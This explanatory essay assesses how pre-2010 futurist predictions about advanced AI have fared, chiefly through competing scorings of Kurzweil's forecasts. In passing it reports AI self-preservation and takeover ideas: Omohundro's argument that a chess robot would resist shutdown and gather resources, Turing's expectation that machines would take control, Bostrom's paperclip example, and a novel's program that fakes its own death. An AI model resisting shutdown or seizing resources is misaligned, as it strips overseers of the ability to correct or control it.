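# How pre-2010 futurist writing about advanced AI has held up

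## Who wrote about advanced AI before 2010, and what kinds of claims did they make?

Before 2010, a few roboticists, computer scientists, inventors and philosophers, and one working novelist, wrote books, essays and conference papers about artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or surpass human minds. They tried to predict when such machines would arrive, how engineers would build them, and how people would respond. Most of these texts appeared between the early 1980s and 2009, when no AI system came near the abilities they described. Many of the years the writers named have passed or are near, so a reader at the end of 2026 can check much of what they wrote.

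### Good's argument and the vocabulary that grew from it

Much of this writing goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

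Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a machine that already surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and it leaves open how hard each further improvement would be. His premises allow the explosion to be slow, or to stall, if each redesign takes much more effort than the last. Good also predicted that the machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, and he expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". These predictions don't follow from the argument, and it doesn't depend on them. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, but several later writers used his reasoning as a warning.

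In a 1949 lecture, John von Neumann described automata that build ever more complex automata, a process he thought could become "explosive" above a critical size. In 1951, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them at some stage to take control. Both appear in a timeline that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

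Human-level AI roughly means a machine that can do all the intellectual work a person can, but authors defined it differently. Kurzweil (1990), in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, pointed out that computers could already think if the test was performing particular tasks that take intelligence in people, but not if it was matching the full range of human ability. A predicted date for "thinking machines" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test its author meant.

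In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the ablest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

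The term "singularity" in this sense comes from Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), though he credited von Neumann with an earlier and looser use. Vinge meant the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because minds greater than human have taken over driving progress. An intelligent computer was only one of the ways he thought this could happen. Large networks might "wake up", interfaces might become so intimate that their users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treated the singularity and Good's explosion as the same thing. But in Vinge's essay the explosion is a mechanism, while the singularity is the end of foresight that follows from superhuman minds. People merged with computers could also bring it about.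 Ray Kurzweil later gave the word another meaning, a transformation of human life that he dated to 2045.

### The writers

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He mainly argued that molecular machines would one day build almost anything atom by atom, and he expected AI to speed up their design. He also thought that superhuman machines were coming and would be dangerous, but that built-in rules or physical confinement would let people use their results safely. Vinge admired the book but rejected this argument about safety.

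Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that hardware was what limited machine intelligence. He predicted that once cheap computers matched the brain's processing power, robots as able as people would follow and eventually inherit the world from us. He made this case in *Mind Children* (1988), a 1998 article on the hardware estimate, and *Robot* (1999), comparing computers with brains in MIPS (millions of computer instructions per second). His own teachers disagreed. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, maintained that existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

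Hugo de Garis, an Australian who built experimental "artificial brains", wrote about godlike machines, which he called artilects, in a 1989 article, a 2005 book and a 2008 conference paper. In the conference paper, *The Artilect War*, he predicted that a dispute over whether to build artilects would dominate world politics and end in a war that would kill billions late in the twenty-first century. By 2008 he was running a brain-building project at Xiamen University in China.

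Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition software, followed his 1990 book with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued for a "law of accelerating returns", under which information technologies improve exponentially and the rate of improvement itself rises. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, argued in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

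The American economist Robin Hanson asked in 1994 what would happen if engineers copied brains into software before they understood how to write a mind from scratch. He returned to the economics of intelligent machines in 2008. He argues that ordinary economic theory still applies when the workers are software, and that it predicts very fast growth and falling human wages, since anyone can copy a program cheaply.

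Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote a paper in 1997 on when superintelligence might arrive. In 2003 he argued that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goal its makers gave it, however trivial. His example was a machine set to make paperclips, which might turn the Earth into paperclip factories.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Kurzweil and Moravec with alarm. In a 2000 *Wired* article, he urged scientists to give up some research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology because those fields could let small groups cause mass destruction.

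Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute, changed his views over time. In 1996 he wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible. By 2001 he was designing a "friendly" AI, and by 2008 he was writing about AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In most of this work he argued that a seed AI, a small program written by a few people, could rewrite itself into a superintelligence. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave a general reason for worry. He argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and gather resources, aims he called the basic AI drives.

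### What AI could do while they wrote

The commercial success of the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies rules that engineers write after interviewing specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the best known one, XCON, which started with 480 rules for configuring the VAX computers made by DEC. DEC boasted that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, the market collapsed, and AI went into a slump that lasted about two decades.

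Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, were out of favour for most of this time. One leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. Interest revived after a 1986 paper in *Nature* showed how to train networks with several layers, and by 1996 a commercial cheque-reading machine used one to recognise digits. Even so, according to Haigh's companion column, *Between the Booms*, they stayed marginal until the 2010s. By the end of the 1990s home computers could take usable dictation. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, used special-purpose chips and extensive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Moravec, who had spent his career on robots, reckoned in 2004 that the self-steering vehicles then in development had about the brainpower of a guppy.

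### Six kinds of claim

From that position the authors made claims of very different sorts, and a writer can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

| Kind of claim | What it concerns | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When a given ability arrives | Bostrom made a case for superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. |
| Technical route | Which machines and methods produce it | De Garis expected engineers to evolve artilects with genetic algorithms, which test many designs and recombine the best. |
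| Speed | How fast progress runs, above all in the "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence | Vinge thought the runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. |
| Failure modes | How AI systems go wrong | Omohundro argued that even a robot designed only to play chess would resist being switched off. |
| Social reactions | How people and economies respond | Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher jobs, until real technological unemployment arrived. |
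| Political divisions | Who lines up against whom | De Garis predicted "Cosmists" who want artilects, "Terrans" who oppose them, and "Cyborgs" who want to become them. |

These claims depend on one another. De Garis's political predictions require AI to improve slowly, with household robots getting a little smarter every year, so that people grow alarmed and parties have time to form and arm themselves. Vinge asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the singularity, and could compare it only to the rise of humankind. On his timetable, people would have no time to form a party in response to superintelligence. He also thought politics would make little difference beforehand, because each step brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only lets another get there first.

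### Forecasts, conditionals and stories

The same writers also made three kinds of claims, often within a few pages. One is the dated forecast, which names an outcome and a time and can be checked once that time has passed. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results in thirty years' time, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

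Vinge's essay also contains a conditional prediction. He wrote that if single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, the singularity might never come, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work that increasingly complex chips require.

In the 1970s Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations a second, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble that much computing power in about ten years. Nobody launched such an effort, so his conditional forecast was never tested. Readers can easily forget the condition and mistake it for a failed forecast for the mid-1980s.

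An illustrative story makes a possibility concrete. Vinge, for example, imagines the researchers who accidentally set off the runaway saying "We were just tweaking some parameters", but he isn't predicting their exact words. It is harder to tell whether de Garis is illustrating or forecasting. In his story, smarter products lead to public debate, the debate to political parties, and the parties to assassinations of company heads, a Terran coup and finally war. If this is a forecast, it is a compound prediction, which comes true only if all its parts do. If each of seven steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. Each added detail makes the story less probable, even as it makes it more vivid. De Garis also leaves his confidence unclear. In one short paper he writes that the war "will" kill billions, that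 the dispute "may lead to" it, and that it "is likely". It is fairest to judge each step separately and not to count a correct early step as support for the war at the end.

### Who is missing

These ten are the writers people still read, so they are a poor sample of everyone who wrote about advanced AI before 2010. In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI or something like it. Eighteen came from what he called a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" who gathered in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, or knew people who did. Contractors for Yudkowsky's institute had assembled the collection, and Muehlhauser suspected that it included many forecasts because the contractors could find them easily. It had only three forecasts from the years 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec. In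 his own reading, Muehlhauser found several others that the collection lacked.

The ten were all men. Seven were American, Moravec had made his career in the United States, and most of them knew or read one another. Moravec (1986) reviewed Drexler's book for *Technology Review*. Drexler (2018) mentioned in *Reframing Superintelligence* that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee. Kurzweil and de Garis argued on BBC television. Agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Vinge based his date largely on the hardware trend, for which he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*, and Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec's work on the retina, so when the three give similar dates, they are partly repeating one calculation.

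Forgotten writers may well have made worse predictions, since badly wrong predictions give nobody a reason to reprint a book, but some did well. The 2012 timeline lists Cade, who in 1966 described nations racing to hand their decisions to superhuman machines because they feared domination by rivals that had already done so. It also lists Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), about a program that learns to preserve itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death, three decades before Omohundro's paper. Muehlhauser was looking for early versions of ideas that later became important, so his list is also a selection of successes.

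Another gap is harder to fill because most early AI researchers published nothing about how fast they expected the field to move. Muehlhauser thinks the sceptics among them may have had less reason to write than the optimists. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky pressed John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more hopeful, but Pierce replied that he did not know what was going to happen, which gives us no prediction to score. The gap is wider outside English, and Haigh warns that the usual histories have treated AI as almost entirely an Anglo-American project. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose during the years that English-language histories call an AI winter.

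Surviving quotations are not always reliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and people still repeat the line. Minsky denied the prediction as soon as he saw it in print, and colleagues said the reporter had invented other quotations. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that depend on face-to-face contact.

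## How accurate do systematic scorings find these writers?

Almost all the systematic scoring of these writers concerns Kurzweil. He made hundreds of dated predictions, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Estimates of his accuracy range from 7 to 94 per cent. The scorers disagree more about how to count the predictions than about what had happened by those dates.

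The other writers are harder to score because most of their predictions had no deadline. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort predictions about AI into four types. Timeline and outcome predictions are the only type with deadlines. Scenarios are conditional predictions, such as Hanson's about what cheap, easily copied AI would do to human workers. Plans are claims that a particular project would work, for example that engineers could build an AI by scanning a brain and simulating the scan. "Issues and metastatements" are general claims about AI, such as Omohundro's basic AI drives.

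The paper also distinguishes six ways of making a prediction: causal models, non-causal models (which extend a trend without explaining it), the "outside view" (which groups a case with similar ones), philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Kurzweil combined several of these. He extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He then used his judgement as an inventor to predict how cheaper computing would change schools, telephones and wars, and the scorings mostly test these later predictions.

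Armstrong and colleagues tested the first step by imagining history going differently. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is meant to cover both biological evolution and computing, but a few more meteor impacts could have delayed complex life by millions of years, so no law can have fixed its timing. It is much harder to imagine a technological civilisation lasting through the past fifty years without exponential progress in computing. They therefore accept the law as a description of trends in computing and treat the rest as a literary device.

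### The scorings of Kurzweil

Kurzweil has graded himself twice. In January 2010 a blogger, Michael Anissimov, listed seven of the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book made 108 predictions for that year, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), calculated this as a 94.4 per cent success rate. In October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By that count, 127 of the 147, or 86 per cent, were correct or essentially correct.

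For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the account of 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated the statements in random order on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, and Armstrong told them to ask whether it would have been useful to someone making plans in 1999.

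The nine volunteers made 531 judgments: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 undecided. Armstrong reported this as 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. One volunteer rated every statement, supplying almost a third of the judgments, but averaging by volunteer changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. The Youtopia assessment was not blinded or randomised, so it deserves less weight.

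Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They were less impressed by Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions, which suggested to them that he made poor use of feedback.

His predictions for 2019 did much worse. In a 2020 follow-up, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements on the same scale, making 3,078 judgments. About half were "false". Karnofsky noted in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that false and weakly false ratings outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

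The volunteers agreed perfectly on five statements and rated them all false. In them, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and that a person could be fooled about whether someone else was physically present. He also expected a fully convincing artificial environment for the sense of touch to be widely available. People would use it for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it even when a human partner was nearby.

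The best-rated statement was that a human underclass would still exist, with a mean of 1.3 on a scale where 1 is "true". Plenty of people in 1999 expected technology to bring about something close to utopia, so this prediction was less trivial than it may look. The next best, at 1.4, was that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases somewhere stored practically every move they made. This prediction is more specific and harder to dismiss as a safe guess.

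In 2022 a software engineer published a much stricter grading of Kurzweil's predictions, in which 4 out of 59, or 7 per cent, passed. A prediction passed only if all of it was true as written. Including some doubtful cases raised the score to 7 out of 62, or 11 per cent. The engineer took the predictions from a Wikipedia list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86 per cent figure.

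### Why the scores differ so much

| Scoring | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself, January 2010 | 108 about 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil himself, October 2010 | 147 about 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |
| One engineer, 2022 | 59 from several books and dates | 7% | 93% |

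("Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true".)

Part of the difference comes from which predictions were scored. The first four rows all concern one book and one year. The Wikipedia list mixes several books, with target dates from 1985 to 2019, and more than half of its entries are for 2019, a year for which the volunteers also gave Kurzweil low marks. The list omits one of his clearest successes, a prediction in his 1990 book that a computer would soon beat the world chess champion, but it also omits some failures, such as his claim that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019.

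Scorers found 108, 147 or 172 predictions in the same book for the same year, depending on how they divided the text. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued over two statements, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." One of the assessors had marked the first false and the second true. The statements score one out of two if counted separately, but zero out of one if counted as a single prediction, because half of it is wrong.

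One reader defended splitting the prediction in two because "though" joins two independent assertions, and either could have proved wrong. Another thought the second statement only clarified the first, since predicting intelligent roads mainly for long journeys already implies that local streets will not have them. Others pointed out that the first claim is far more ambitious.

Hardly anyone in 1999 would have bet on most local roads becoming intelligent within ten years, so Kurzweil showed no foresight by saying they would not. A scorer could correct for this by weighting each prediction by how surprising it was. Suppose informed people in 1999 would have given his prediction of intelligent roads a 10 per cent chance and his prediction that local roads would stay conventional a 99 per cent chance. If a correct prediction with probability *p* earns −log₂ *p* points, the intelligent roads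 are worth 3.3 points and the conventional local roads about 0.014. Getting only the local roads right then earns less than half of one per cent of the available credit, instead of the 50 per cent it earns when both predictions count equally. But these probabilities are invented for the example, and no scorer has real ones from 1999 to use.

Kurzweil's own report contains similar pairs. He counted one correct prediction for saying that people would have sexual experiences at a distance, and another for adding that the lack of touch would keep virtual sex out of the mainstream. Splitting predictions can also lower his score. The five unanimous failures for 2019 nearly all depend on convincing virtual presence, so they are close to one mistake counted five times.

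Scores depend heavily on how the scorer reads individual words. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves, and he illustrated it with a travel jacket that had 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He called that essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk, and expected the extra cores in new processors to bring the total up to a dozen.

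Kurzweil had also said that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009. In defence he cited, among other evidence, a forecast that one type would reach 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie used a very similar forecast to argue that such chips were a niche product, so the two disagreed only about the meaning of "commonly". One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil calls a thing "common" once it is on sale, and "typical" once it no longer surprises anyone. That reader would call a thing typical only if its absence were surprising.

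Under such loose readings, a prediction can count as correct even if it was already true when it was made. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that they would be embedded in clothing and surroundings, with images written directly onto the retina. Rennie objected that if smartphones are enough to fulfill this prediction, it was already true when Kurzweil spoke, and much of his audience may have been carrying smartphones at the time.

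Kurzweil also mixed fiction with forecasts. In his main text he wrote only that a new class of drugs would help to reduce cancer. In a dialogue elsewhere in the book, a woman from the future tells him that those drugs and other treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that. Rennie called this having it both ways. A scorer who counts the dialogue finds a bold failure rather than a cautious claim.

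Independent judges also disagreed about vaguely worded statements. The 2020 volunteers disagreed most about the statement that computation was everywhere, so that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7. The highest possible value is 2, which would occur if half the judges chose each end of the scale.

Lateness, which Kurzweil emphasises, explains only a small part of the gap between his own score and the one nine volunteers gave him. He argued that his predictions were for decades, not single years. He had expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and he counted himself only slightly wrong because IBM planned to start one up in 2012. He applies the same reasoning to his date of 2029 for a machine that can pass as human. But the 12 predictions he rated essentially correct add only 8 percentage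 points to his score. Without them he would still claim 78 per cent, while the volunteers, who also allowed him until 2011, gave him 42. The remaining gap must come from how each side divided and read the text.

The engineer read the text very strictly. Kurzweil had predicted computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. The engineer judged that only the book-sized ones existed and failed the whole entry. Kurzweil had also predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use by 2019. The engineer failed this too, because the word "and" required both to be. That is fair to the sentence as written, but it hides how neural networks had become the main method in AI by then. On a five-point scale, a judge could have given partial credit.

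None of these scores adjusts for difficulty. Kurzweil earned a full mark for saying that portable computers would get lighter and thinner. The few predictions the engineer passed were mostly safe guesses too, such as that the world economy would avoid a collapse and that deaf people would use cochlear implants. Admirers argue that a low score is forgivable for someone who makes bold predictions. The engineer replied that this would make sense only if some of the bold predictions had come true.

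It is hard to judge in hindsight which predictions were bold. Kurzweil often gets credit for predicting in 1990, when only about two million people had internet access, that the public would go online. But Rennie pointed out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

Armstrong wrote that even a 30 per cent success rate was much better than chance. When readers asked what he meant by chance, he said that it was a subjective impression and that the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to give a base rate. One reader recalled marking each prediction in the 1999 book as plausible or not while in high school. A set of copies marked this way would have made a good control group, although agreeing with a prediction is easier than thinking of it.

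The volunteers' percentages are shares of judgments, not of statements. In 2020 about 12 per cent of judgments were "true", but this does not mean that 12 per cent of the predictions came true. If you average the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". The engineer took this as evidence that the real figure was about 3 per cent. But averaging pulls disputed statements towards the middle, and by the same rule only 32 statements, or 30 per cent, round to "false".

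### Was he right but ten years early?

Some readers suspect that Kurzweil's predictions come true, but later than he said. They usually say that his predictions for 2009 look like the real 2019. This would fit either a constant ten-year delay or change since 1999 at half the speed he expected. His predictions for 2019 should match the real 2029 if the delay is constant, or 2039 if change runs at half speed. One reader of the 2020 results gave the constant delay a 15 per cent chance and half speed a 25 per cent chance.

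Nobody seems to have repeated the 2013 exercise to find out. The usual evidence is a forum thread called "Kurzweil's 2009 is our 2019", which a reader of Karnofsky's post also cited. The link to the thread no longer works.

The delay varies from one technology to another, so a single figure of ten years does not describe them all. A reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* years later noticed that speech transcription, glasses with live captions and translation apps had become usable only within the previous few years, while chips made of carbon nanotubes still seemed far off. That reader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software. Later events fit that view. The engineer marked as failed a prediction that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field, and programs that do so spread widely within a few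 years. At the end of 2026, people still do most of the driving, chips are still made of silicon, and hardly anyone prefers simulated touch to real touch.

Some predictions also come true for reasons their author never gave. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. Video calls had been good enough for years, but people preferred to meet in person, and both claims were false in 2019. Both became true for a time in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the organiser of the follow-up told volunteers, who were working that spring, to judge the world of 2019.

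A rising score would not prove much either. Most of Kurzweil's statements describe things that will stay true once they become true, so his total should rise as technology advances. To support the claim of a ten-year delay, many of the misses would have to come true about ten years late.

### How other futurists compare

Kurzweil's high opinion of his own record is not unusual. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines reports that he judged 66 per cent of his own 1990s forecasts for 2025 correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct, for a total of 88 per cent, close to Kurzweil's 86. Another futurist gave himself five out of ten, but most commenters on a technology forum gave him zero.

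Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the best comparison that used outside judges. He wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. To avoid picking writers who were famous for being right, he chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and had the consultancy Arb Research score their non-fiction. Arb covered roughly a third of it in about eight weeks. Its staff extracted the predictions, and contractors helped to mark each one as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it.

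Karnofsky reports results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. He left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages, but the fifth column below counts them as failures. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, as a share of all | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Difficult ones right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 35% | 44% | 10 of 21 |
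| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 40% | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 28% | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly, and some of his successes were predictions that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. He was right that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere he had predicted that medicine would conquer it.

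Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre but far from clueless. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), reached a similar verdict: "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either." With undecided judgments left out in the same way, Kurzweil scores about 48 per cent for 2009 and 27 per cent for 2019. His predictions for ten years ahead did about as well as Clarke's for thirty or more, and his predictions for twenty years ahead did worse than Heinlein's. The comparison is rough because different people judged the two sets and Kurzweil's predictions may have been harder.

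Arb offered a small payment for each error that readers found, and the discussion under Karnofsky's post shows that a score could depend on how a single phrase was read. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, and a reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. Arb's data collector answered that Heinlein meant mass travel. The reader then checked his own copy, found the passage in a discussion of hospitals for old people on the Moon, and accepted that the context favoured Arb's reading.

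Heinlein also predicted that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft, and Arb had marked this right because autopilots exist. After the reader objected, the data collector changed the mark to "ambiguous", though the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss. They never agreed about Heinlein's line that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door" and would be "yours when you pay for it". Arb took this as a failed prediction of cheap commercial flights, while the reader took it as a conditional prediction that the technology would be ready for any government willing to fund it.

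The engineer thought Arb too generous overall. It had marked as right a passage about computers in sport that was mostly questions, and another about what "may well" happen, which nothing could have proved wrong. Separately, even Karnofsky's sample could favour writers with good foresight, because authors whose imagined futures soon looked silly may never have become part of a Big Three.

Scoring predictions with language models still involves judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI's models to extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. The number of predictions extracted varied between runs, from 6 to 17 with GPT-4o and from 12 to 17 with the later model o1. In a typical run, 10 of the model's predictions matched Arb's, and 7 of those received the same score. Some of that agreement arose because Spicer had adjusted the instructions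 to bring the scores closer to Arb's.

Professional futurists have done about as well as the novelists. About 45 per cent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), one of the best-known works in the field, were accurate, according to a 2002 paper. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95 per cent confident in their forecasts, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but he thinks a hit rate of 40 to 50 per cent on interesting questions is still useful. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were likewise informative, but he was far too sure of them.

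The engineer who gave Kurzweil 7 per cent thought less of futurists after grading others from a Wikipedia list. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent on the first part of a 1997 book, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent. Others were too vague to score, such as Alvin Toffler, who tended to call trends unstoppable shortly before they ended.

Much of the engineer's essay is about why these people failed. They applied one or two big ideas, often an exponential curve, to every subject, and knew most of the subjects only superficially. They also treated their favourite technology as a cure for everything and seldom studied their past mistakes. Kurzweil, for example, wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year annually. The actual annual rise was about 0.2 years in the United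 States and 0.3 worldwide. By rounding the figure up, he made a fairly steady trend look like an accelerating one.

For contrast, the engineer looked at people with better records. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and then Google, made nine predictions in 2004 and got about half right, or seven or eight if roughly accurate ones count. Microsoft executives wrote memos in the 1990s that described in detail how important the web browser would become. Yegge and the executives knew their field thoroughly and criticised their own errors. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets by waiting for someone to make a rash claim and betting against it, so he would almost never predict a large change before it was obvious.

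The engineer chose these successful forecasters from memory because they had been right, and most of them were looking only five or ten years ahead. The comparison therefore can't show that deep knowledge would have made the futurists more accurate. Kurzweil was too optimistic even about speech recognition, his own speciality. He founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter and expected to have one by 1985. In 1999, after many more years in the field, he predicted that by 2009 people would create most of their text by speaking.

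## When did they expect human-level AI, and how do those dates look now?

The earliest predictions were wrong. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, Moravec at first hoped for human equivalence in the 1980s, and Yudkowsky expected the singularity by 2020. Most of the later dates fall between 2028 and 2045. AI at the end of 2026 is close enough to what some of these predictions describe that judging them depends on exactly what each author predicted.

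### The dates as their authors gave them

Vinge gave two deadlines in the same essay, which he presented in March 1993. He believed that people would create "greater than human intelligence" within the next thirty years, which meant by March 2023. He then added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." People usually quote the second deadline, which is seven years later.

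In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that he still thought the singularity was "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future", and he kept the same dates. But he now described creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", a harder test than the one he set in 1993. At that time he also counted people whose computers made them superhumanly intelligent, and he suggested that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

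Moravec revised his dates several times. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that computers were up to a million times too slow to see and hear as people do. He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years and provide "a means for achieving human equivalence, perhaps by the next decade". He later recalled that by the end of the 1970s he thought human equivalence would take about twenty years, and only with as much effort as the weapons laboratories had put into their work.

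Readers disagree about when Moravec's 1988 book predicted human-level AI would arrive. A wiki entry titled *Hans Moravec* takes the date to be 2010. It credits him for his hardware forecast, since hardware reached the level he projected for 2010 in 2008, and asks why the AI did not follow. Other readers think he meant 2028, or some time between 2010 and 2030.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028, a figure given in both the book and the publisher's description. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted the book's opening, which predicted that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. The earlier date of 2010 comes from a sentence about hardware. Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, then before 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would have the power a humanlike mind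 needs, and by 2030 a $1,000 personal computer would have it too. When he retold the history in 2004, he gave only the date for a cheap machine, "about 2020 or 2030".

Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) predicted robots with the competence of a reptile between about 2000 and 2010, robots that learn like small mammals by 2020, and robots that rehearse their tasks in simulation by 2030. By 2040, a robot would have "most of the abilities of a human being". At the end of the 1990s, his *Rise of the Robots* again gave 2040, this time for "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". The line printed above that article gives the date as 2050, ten years later than Moravec's own.

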